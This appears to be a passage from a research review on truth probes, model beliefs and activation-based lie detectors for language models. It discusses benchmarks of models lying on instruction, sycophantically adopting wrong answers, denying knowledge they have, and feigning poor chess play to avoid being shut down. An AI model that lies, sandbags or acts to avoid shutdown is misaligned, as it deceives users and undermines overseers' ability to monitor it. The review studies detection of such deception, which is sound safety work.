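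A probe's reading can also change more than the model's own assessment of its answer. Tran found that a probe gave wrong answers higher scores when Qwen2.5-7B repeated them, and also had the model judge whether each answer was true. When the user only asked again and the answer stayed wrong, the probability the model gave to "true" rose by just 0.012 on average, far less than the probe's estimate did. In another condition, the user called the model's answer wrong and suggested an incorrect one. The probe's AUROC for correctness then fell from 0.848 to 0.649 on questions absent from its training data, while the AUROC of the model's own judgements went from 0.852 to 0.862.

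When the model gave in and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the probability it gave to its answer being true fell by 0.845 on average, so it apparently disbelieved many of the answers it had just adopted. The probe's estimate fell too, so the probe and the model's judgement disagreed mainly about answers the model kept. If the model's judgement is the better guide to belief, the probe's rising scores for repeated errors don't show that the model became more convinced of them.

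### Personas with outdated beliefs

Role-play changed the readings much less in a study of historical personas. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each persona, they compared 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. A probe that reads the facts should score both sets alike, while one that reads the persona's beliefs should score the first set higher.

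They made Llama 3.3 70B adopt each persona in four ways:

- **System prompt.** It describes the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- **Examples in the prompt.** Up to 32 biographical questions and answers suggest the character without naming him or her.
- **Finetuning.** The model trains on 300 questions answered in character.
- **Open Character Training.** The model trains to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then trains on descriptions of itself in that role.

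The probes were built from Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much the persona changed the probe's score for falsehoods it believed and for falsehoods it rejected, then subtracted the second change from the first. On the probe's scale, the difference was 0.86 for system prompts, 0.46 for 32 examples, 0.93 for finetuning and 0.56 for Open Character Training. Scores fell for the rejected falsehoods. The believed ones mostly avoided this fall, but they didn't move into the range of true statements.

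For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after training on narrow harmful data, here bad medical advice. The table scales scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The last two columns show how often the models defended a false claim when challenged and how often they relied on it when answering a related question.

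| Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison is rough because the misaligned models were tested on different statements. Their probe result is for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while their behavioural results cover thirteen categories. The figure of 0.12 is also less certain than the others, because Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere give the same value as a difference between the two sets of falsehoods at layer 30. They found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance around that layer when the statements were in chat format.

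Ordinary finetuning on a persona changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's score or on the model's willingness to defend the claims. This supports reading such role-play as performance. The Open Character Training result is harder to explain if the probe reads belief, because those models defended false claims about as often as the misaligned ones but showed a smaller change in the probe's score. Within the finetuned personas, the probe's score weakly predicted which claims a model would defend. Models defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it.

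Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and their results give some support to this concern. The falsehoods that the personas believed scored 0.43 after finetuning, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38. That is more than a third of the way from typical false statements to typical true ones. Many people once wrote these plausible claims down as fact, so a probe sensitive to likelihood would also give them intermediate scores. If the probes work this way, a Darwin prompt could raise the aether claim's score simply because the claim fits the surrounding text.

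To check whether the truth probe was only detecting what the persona would say, the researchers trained another probe to separate the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.003, so they are unlikely to be the same probe. They may still detect related things, because probes with perpendicular directions can give correlated scores if the features they detect tend to vary together.

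### A character's belief and the true state

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether a character's belief and the true state can each be read from the same activations. In a story like the ones they used, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Unless she sees the swap, Noor still believes the pitcher holds oat milk.

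They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", then fitted linear probes to the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. One probe predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and another predicted whether the main character believed it. Probes could predict the true state from heads in many layers. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. On some heads, a single four-way probe could identify both answers.

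Zhu and colleagues describe the true state as the model's own belief, but their probe may only be reading which milk the coworker put in the pitcher last. That would be enough to label the statements correctly, since the pitcher holds almond milk whether or not Noor sees the swap. Noor's belief is harder to label this way because it also depends on what she saw.

The model also seems to use this information. By default, it answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true, but only 33% when it was false. Zhu and colleagues shifted the attention heads along the direction for false statements that the character believes. This raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. Shifting along random directions had almost no effect.

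A model can therefore carry information about more than one point of view on the same statement, and which one a probe reads depends on the probe's training labels. If Noor always saw the swap, the labels could not distinguish the two points of view, as in Jayabahu's game.

Keeping track of who is speaking is useful to a model because its training text comes from many authors, some more reliable than others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model groups authors with shared features into personas and uses these to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* adds that, with enough training, a model also learns, more slowly, a representation of truth that doesn't depend on an author's vocabulary. According to Lampinen and colleagues' summary of the paper, this can happen because true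 statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A feature learned for this purpose would naturally depend on the earlier text.

### Which explanation fits

Some probes stop working when the context changes. Contrast-Consistent Search, which doesn't use truth labels, usually did better than chance on Lampinen and colleagues' questions when no conversation came before them, but after a long conversation it sometimes failed even on general science questions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the directions that separate true from false statements with and without context in four models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and closer together in middle layers. But the paper also notes that Bao and colleagues' probes, which were trained on plain factual statements, still worked on questions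 about a supplied passage.

Lampinen and colleagues' probe gave reversed answers on the conversation's topic, stayed correct on general science, and changed its answers to match the side of whoever was speaking. A probe that had merely stopped working should drift towards chance, so something systematic in the activations must have produced this pattern. The most natural candidate is what the current speaker believes, and the probe's training would not have ruled this out. When the model is an honest assistant, its answers, the role's beliefs and the facts all agree. In the added opposite-day examples, the speaker still knows the facts but says the opposite. These examples stopped the probe from relying on the model's answers, but a probe that read the speaker's belief would have fitted every one of them.

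This explanation doesn't easily account for the weaker effects of personas set up by a prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues found only small changes. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on answers that disobey instructions, and it mostly kept tracking the truth when a model played a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Sturgeon and colleagues read the probe on statements in the user's turn, which the model isn't asserting, but they report that moving the statements to the model's turn made no significant difference. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the model's earlier replies had argued for the claims at length, which may commit it to the role more firmly than a description does. No one has compared a description and a long conversation using the same probe, statements and model.

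Gemma's belief could have changed temporarily. By the end of the chakra conversation, its answers all agreed with the inverted reading, and a state that guided those answers could count as a belief. To tell such a belief from a performance, researchers would have to run robustness and generality tests like those of Slocum and colleagues during the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not run such tests, but they found that the readings moved partway back when the model criticized its earlier claims about chakras in a further exchange.

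The inverted readings don't represent the model's default belief. Replaying a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so in a new chat Gemma would again reject most of the claims about chakras.

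## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, Gemma's answers and the probe's readings reversed together. That doesn't show that the state the probe reads produced the answers, because something else could have changed both. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes probing as a correlational method for this reason.

Suppose an activation has two entries that both vary with truth, but the later layers compute the model's answer from the first one alone. A probe could read truth accurately from the second entry, yet changing that entry would have no effect on the output. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a possible real case. Probes could decode a state called "Audience Expertise" from a model's activations, but pushing the activations along the direction for that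 state didn't change the model's behaviour. Pushing them along some other directions had the predicted effects.

A belief is supposed to guide behaviour. Someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella, and decision theorists infer people's beliefs from choices like this one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual methods don't carry over to language models. A researcher can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in the model's activations, but still require that a belief guide what the model does.

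### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. Herrmann and Levinstein summarize them as follows:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses the activations in the right way to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, in principle, represent the property wrongly.

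A truth probe's score is relevant only to the first condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) helps explain why the third condition is separate. On the philosopher Dretske's account, smoke can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Unlike a belief, information in this sense can't be false. Other accounts of information allow for error.

Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that Harding included it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The paper rejects the condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein call the condition redundant for belief, since any state that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly.

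For truth probes, however, the condition matters in practice, because researchers can observe a false belief only on a statement the model gets wrong. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the state should mark that statement as true, and the model should act on it, for instance by sending a visitor to Sydney to see the federal parliament.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

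Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first, accuracy, requires the state to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are meant to help explain why models do well. People make a similar assumption when they try to understand a speaker of an unknown language, and they start with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before topics like monetary policy. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this criterion on affirmative sentences. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text failed it because they did worse than chance on some datasets.

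Accuracy is an awkward criterion for distinguishing a model's beliefs from the facts. A probe that corrects the model's misconceptions, as in the earlier example, would be more accurate than one that reads its beliefs perfectly. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but decided this would be much harder to test. They treat true beliefs as a starting point and expect researchers to look for false ones later.

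Coherence requires a probe's readings of related statements to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and the method should also work on combinations of statements. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did badly on coherence because adding "not" to a statement often failed to reverse their output. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes for LLaMA 30b were coherent under negation but barely tracked truth, so this kind of coherence doesn't show that a probe reads the right thing.

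Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark's probes carried over from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, while Orgad and colleagues' probes mostly failed to carry over between different kinds of task. A direction that meant "true" for one subject and "false" for another would also fail this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the criterion is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model could track truth differently in different subjects, so a lack of uniformity is weaker evidence against belief than the model's failure to use what the probe reads.

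A state meets the "use" requirement only if the model relies on it to produce its output. In one imagined test, a user wants to save money and asks which of two record players to buy, one for $50 and one for $75. Researchers push the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the $75 player because it is cheaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. "Audience Expertise" would fail such a test.

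Testing whether a model uses a representation is easier for grammar than for belief. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because the model's output also depends on its goal. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a model whose goal is to deceive as much as one whose goal is to inform.

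### Shifting activations along a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tested use by changing LLaMA-2's activations while it judged statements about Spanish words. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They fitted a probe on other sentences, such as statements about cities, and took its truth direction.
2. They scaled this direction to give a vector θ. By the probe's own scoring, adding θ to the average false statement makes it as true as the average true one.
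3. They gave the model two Spanish vocabulary statements labelled true or false, followed by a third one to label.
4. They added θ to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted θ if it was true. The model then computed everything that depends on those activations as usual.
5. They compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" with those from an unaltered run.

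Marks and Tegmark chose where to intervene from their earlier experiment, in which they copied activations from a prompt about Toronto into one about Chicago. They shifted the activations at the statement's last word and full stop, in the layers where copying had affected the output. At the very end of the prompt, the activations already encode the answer, and decoding them directly gives words like "true" and "TRUE", so a shift there could change the output without affecting any judgement of the statement.

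Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements shifted towards truth,

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.3. The effect is then 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For true statements, the shift is in the opposite direction, and the effect is the fall in D divided by the same 1.2.

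| Probe's training sentences | Type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
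| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
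| | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Shifts along a direction learned from cities or numbers changed how the models labelled Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the models use something along that direction. Averaged over the two kinds of shift, difference-in-means had the largest effect in seven of the eight combinations of model and truth dataset. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model with probes trained only on affirmative city sentences. In the smaller model, difference-in-means often had a much larger effect than the other probes, although all were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements.

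More accurate probes didn't always have a stronger effect either. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it cut the effect of the difference-in-means direction on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

### Why the best classifier may steer badly

A small example shows how a direction can be good for reading and poor for steering. Suppose that truth raises the first entry of an activation by 1 on average and doesn't affect the second, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Suppose also that both entries vary for unrelated reasons, each with variance 1 and with covariance 0.8 between them. The best linear classifier then uses

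score = h₁ − 0.8h₂

Subtracting part of h₂ cancels much of the noise in h₁, so the variance within each class falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. But steering along this direction also changes h₂, which is unrelated to truth. With Marks and Tegmark's scaling, θ is about (0.61, −0.49), so the intervention moves h₁ only 61% of the way from false to true, even though the classifier's score moves the whole way.

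The same scaling gives difference-in-means a longer shift than any other direction, so it may have won partly by pushing harder. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for the strength of the push. They compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects strongly for noise, like the classifier in the example, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. They set the strength of each intervention so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

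In three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means than the best directions for classifying were. This held for 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment). So difference-in-means doesn't seem to steer better only because it pushes harder, although directions that affect neutral text equally may not disrupt the task equally. If steering with a classifier's direction fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information. "Audience Expertise" might respond to a different direction.

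The choice of direction may also affect whether a probe reads the facts or the model's belief. Take the earlier example of 1,000 statements, where b is 1 for a statement the model believes and −1 for one it disbelieves, and m marks 40 misconceptions that it believes. Suppose that half the statements are true and that the other ten mistakes are true statements the model rejects. The average of b is then 0.96 for true statements and −0.84 for false ones, and the average of m is 0 and 0.08. The difference-in-means score is

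1.8b − 0.08m

This score gives m almost no weight, so it classifies the misconceptions as true, as the model does. A probe trained for accuracy would give m enough weight to classify them as false, even though the model believes them. Difference-in-means should stay closer to what the model believes, unless the trace of a misconception is much stronger in the activations than the belief is.

### All four criteria in one study

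Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria together. They used linear probes, with controls that help separate what the model encodes from what a probe can learn by itself. They probed the outputs of individual attention heads and the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Most truth probes read the residual stream.

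| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth. |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. |
| Coherence | Moderate across models, as measured with calibrated probes and by testing across datasets. |
| Uniformity | Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. |

The results were especially encouraging for attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a belief by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of.

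This is the most direct support so far for a belief-like state. The result on the use criterion matters most, because the other three criteria don't require the state to affect anything. Other work suggests that the results depend heavily on the type of probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that only one of its probe types, sAwMIL, gave directions that were robust, carried over to other data and affected the models' outputs.

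A state that encodes the facts and influences the output could meet all four criteria, because none of them requires testing statements the model gets wrong. To support the belief interpretation, researchers would have to show that the same state marks as true the false statements the model gets wrong, and that changing the state changes what the model does with those statements.

### Changing the answer without changing a belief

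The last two rows of Marks and Tegmark's results show that steering can work without a truth probe. The directions in those rows came from probes trained only to recognize likely text. In the smaller model, the difference-in-means direction for likelihood had a bigger effect than any logistic regression direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish statements. The best truth directions still had a bigger effect, but a changed label alone doesn't show that the intervention acted on a belief.

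Labelling a sentence "TRUE" or "FALSE" is also a narrow behaviour. The record-player test is more demanding because the model must use the altered fact for another purpose. Yang and Jia's steering came closer to such a test because it changed whether models retracted their answers.

Steering can also affect whether a model answers without improving its answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards a state associated with not knowing, then asked them questions the models had previously got wrong. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when they had repeated the error in at most two of five further samples, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they had repeated it in at least four. When a model's samples had included a correct answer, steering rarely produced it. Steering seems to have changed the models' willingness to guess more than it changed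 what they took the answer to be.

### Readouts taken after a question

Asking a model afterwards what it believed has a different problem, because the question changes the model's state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating a later report as evidence of a choice the model had already made.

He demonstrated this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, and any secret choice would have been the same. When he asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

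In a second version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8. When asked, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. In a separate test, both models recovered the underlying value in all 160 cases. When the models were asked the same question repeatedly during a conversation, their answers drifted if no choice had been established and stayed the same if one had. Drifting answers may therefore mean that the model had no earlier belief to change.

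Any probe that reads activations after a follow-up question, such as the "did you lie" probe, may be reading a judgement that the question prompted and that played no part in the original answer. A probe that reads the end of the statement avoids this problem, because later tokens can't affect earlier activations.

The argument applies less directly to lasting beliefs. What a model has learned about Australia's capital is stored in its weights and is the same in every run, so consistent answers to separate questions can still be evidence of what it would assert. Ren and colleagues' test requires such consistency, so it would probably record "no belief" for the secret number. But consistency doesn't prove that a model chose a number beforehand, because a model with a strong preference for 7 might name it every time without having done so.

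Shkolnikov thinks work on activations, including Mendozza and Søgaard's steering experiments, is the kind of evidence that can distinguish an internal representation from a later report. But he says an intervention that makes a model's output more or less truthful shows only that it controls something connected with truthful output, not that the model gives a false answer in order to mislead someone.

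## Why a lie detector needs to know what the model believes

A lie detector has to find answers that a model believes to be false, and some of those answers may be true. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-no questions. It believes 960 of its answers, of which 900 are true and 60 are honest errors. The other 40 are lies, of which 30 are false and 10 are true because the model was mistaken about the fact it was trying to hide. The table compares two imaginary probes, one that reads the facts perfectly and one that reads the model's belief perfectly.

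| Kind of answer | Number | Flags from the probe that reads the facts | Flags from the probe that reads belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest error | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| False lie | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lie that happens to be true | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 90 | 40 |

The probe that reads the facts catches 30 of the 40 lies, and only one in three of its flags is a lie. Better training can't fix this, because the probe already reads the facts perfectly. A summary score can hide the problem. Many studies of lie detection report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it passes. For this probe it is

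½ (30/40 + 900/960) ≈ ½ (0.75 + 0.94) ≈ 0.84

The more often a model is mistaken, the smaller the share of this probe's flags that are lies. If harder questions raised the number of honest errors from 60 to 600, only 30 of the 630 flags would be lies, fewer than one in twenty.

### Test sets without mistaken beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. In the example of 1,000 answers, the honest errors and the accidentally true lies all come from questions about which the model is mistaken, so this filter would remove all 70. The probe that reads the facts would then flag exactly the 30 remaining lies and get a perfect score, just like the probe that reads belief.

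The filter is meant to make sure that a false answer is a lie and not a mistake. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used it for Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, given under system prompts that tell or encourage a model to be honest or to lie. They describe a similar rule for the Harm Pressure questions in Liars' Bench, a large benchmark of lies. Under that rule, a model may be lying if it answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose.

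Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, filtered by consistency instead, keeping a multiple-choice exam question if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral samples, whether or not that answer was correct. They then added a hint in favour of another answer and counted the model as lying if it switched. Their second test covered political topics on which models developed in China often make false statements. For this test, they had another model judge whether each answer was factually false.

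| Test set | How the researchers decide what the model believes | Honest errors | Lies that happen to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | The ordinary assistant's answer, kept only if correct | Removed | Removed |
| Varied Deception (Cooney and colleagues) | The answer under a neutral prompt, kept only if correct | Removed | Removed |
| Harm Pressure choices (Liars' Bench) | Correct answers under harmless phrasings | Removed | Removed |
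| Exam questions with a hint (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Ten identical answers, right or wrong | Kept as honest | Kept as lies |
| Political questions (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | No separate check | Counted as lies | Counted as honest |

Even when a test set keeps the model's mistakes, a probe that reads the facts can do well if there are few of them. Suppose the model's consistent answer is correct on 90% of the exam questions, and the hint picks one of the other three options at random. Honest answers are then true 90% of the time and lies about 3% of the time, so a probe that reads the facts would have

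AUROC = ½ + ½ (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.93

The most flexible probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested scored near 1 on the larger Qwen models. That may be too high for a probe that reads only the facts, but every lie in this test also follows the hint, so the probe could have detected hint-following instead. A sharper test would use only the questions on which the model's consistent answer is wrong. On those questions, every honest answer is false and a third of the lies are true, so a probe that reads the facts would have an AUROC of about 0.33, while one that reads belief would still score 1.

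Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four did better on Varied Deception as the models became more capable. Because of the filter, the models were right about every question in the set, so the probes may have improved because more capable models represent their beliefs more clearly or because they represent the facts more clearly.

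### A corrected detection rate

Later studies often use a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* as a baseline. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained it on facts that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive, the same approach used for two of the probes in the persona tests. According to Cooney and colleagues, the paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones.

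When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this rate only by following the released code where it appears to differ from the method in the paper. The probe scores every token in a reply and averages those scores to get the reply's score. To flag 1% of ordinary replies, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive replies that the probe caught in a set of role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

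Pooling tokens from all the replies can make the threshold too low. Suppose 98 honest replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two honest replies have five tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 flags only about 0.1% of the tokens, well under a 1% limit, but it flags 2% of the replies. A lower threshold also catches more lies, so the detection rate reported at a 1% false-positive rate looks better than it should.

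The correction changes only the threshold, so it does not affect the AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds are unstable, and that a small change such as using a different layer can greatly alter the detection rate.

### Denials of knowledge

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of 72,863 on-policy lies and honest replies in seven datasets. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions came close to chance on most of the datasets, using a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

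In the hardest dataset, the model gets a hazardous multiple-choice question and has to say whether it knows the answer. If it denies knowing an answer it has given correctly elsewhere, the denial counts as a lie. A probe can't detect this lie by reading facts about biology, because whether the denial is true depends on what the model knows.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on this dataset with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A logistic regression trained on other lies had an AUROC of 0.14, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Another probe, trained on half of the dataset after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?", reached 0.94 on the other half. That probe therefore had access to some information that separates lies from honest replies.

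Wording probably explains much of this. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.916 just by checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations. A probe that treats such denials as a sign of honesty would rank most of the lies wrongly, and a probe trained on the dataset could score well by learning to treat them as a sign of lying.

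To remove this clue, they compared only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer," which Llama gave 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. They tested directions that point from the average activation of honest role-play characters to that of deceptive ones. On these replies, the three main role-play directions did no better than random directions for Llama and Qwen, and barely better for Gemma. One of the three did clearly better than random for Mistral.

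They also built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies written by the models. Claude wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. The researchers put the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth.

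The questions may explain that success, since the words of the reply can't. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and in the test itself, lies and honest denials answer different questions. So the direction might detect whether a question is easy for models in general.

An experiment by the research group EleutherAI shows that the question alone can help distinguish lies from honest denials. The researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it always got wrong. They followed each question with the same apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie for the first set and honest for the second. Three other language models, given only the text, separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a smaller Qwen model could answer the question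 was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

Questions that Gemma knows the answer to but similar models don't would help show whether a detector judges by general difficulty, because such a detector would get them wrong. These questions may be rare. In EleutherAI's trivia set, when one of the two models didn't know an answer, the other didn't either about 96% of the time.

### When a contradiction isn't a lie

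In Liars' Bench and similar tests, researchers infer a model's belief from one conversation and assume that the model keeps it in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, explains why this assumption is hard to avoid. Researchers can often find out what a model believes by asking it the same thing in several ways. But a model that is keeping up a lie will answer those questions dishonestly too, so they have to rely on what it says in other conversations.

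The DeepMind researchers found that a prompt may change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only when given strong evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests it wasn't just following instructions. A researcher who compared "I am Qwen" with Gemini's usual answer would record a lie, when the model may have made an honest error.

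Gemini responded differently to role-play scenarios from MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini described its own posture and expression as if writing a story. When told after these scenarios that it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its real identity. A false statement in such a story might be a lie, fiction or obedience, and we can't tell which just because it contradicts the model's usual answer.

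Researchers can't easily infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour, because they don't know its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model's only actions in a chat are its statements, so when two statements conflict, no other action shows which one it believes. Models that use tools may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements.

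Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) met these problems in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, while collecting about 200,000 examples from eight model families. They used 12 settings in which models produced on-policy lies, such as pretending to be bad at chess to avoid being shut down. They asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated conflicting answers as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answers, and its review changed roughly 25% of the labels.

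Some of the changed answers were probably random. If a model is unsure, it can give different answers when asked twice, even when the user's opinion has no effect on it. A rule that counts every change towards the user's opinion as a lie would include random changes in that direction. The final labels also still depend partly on the facts, because Hopkins and colleagues define a lie as a statement that is both false and disbelieved by the model. This leaves out statements that the model disbelieves but that happen to be true.

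In one experiment, researchers finetuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. Unlike probing, this method changes the model and uses its written answer. Training on half the kinds of lie raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. The finetuned detectors transferred between similar settings, such as two in which models claimed to lack an ability, but not from factual lies to role-play.

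Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may not disbelieve some of the statements labelled as lies. In one setting, the model chooses an answer marked with a star but explains its choice by the content of the question. The part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information about how the star affected the choice. The explanation would then be wrong but sincere, and training could not teach the model to report a lie, because it hadn't told one.

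### Model organisms with checked beliefs

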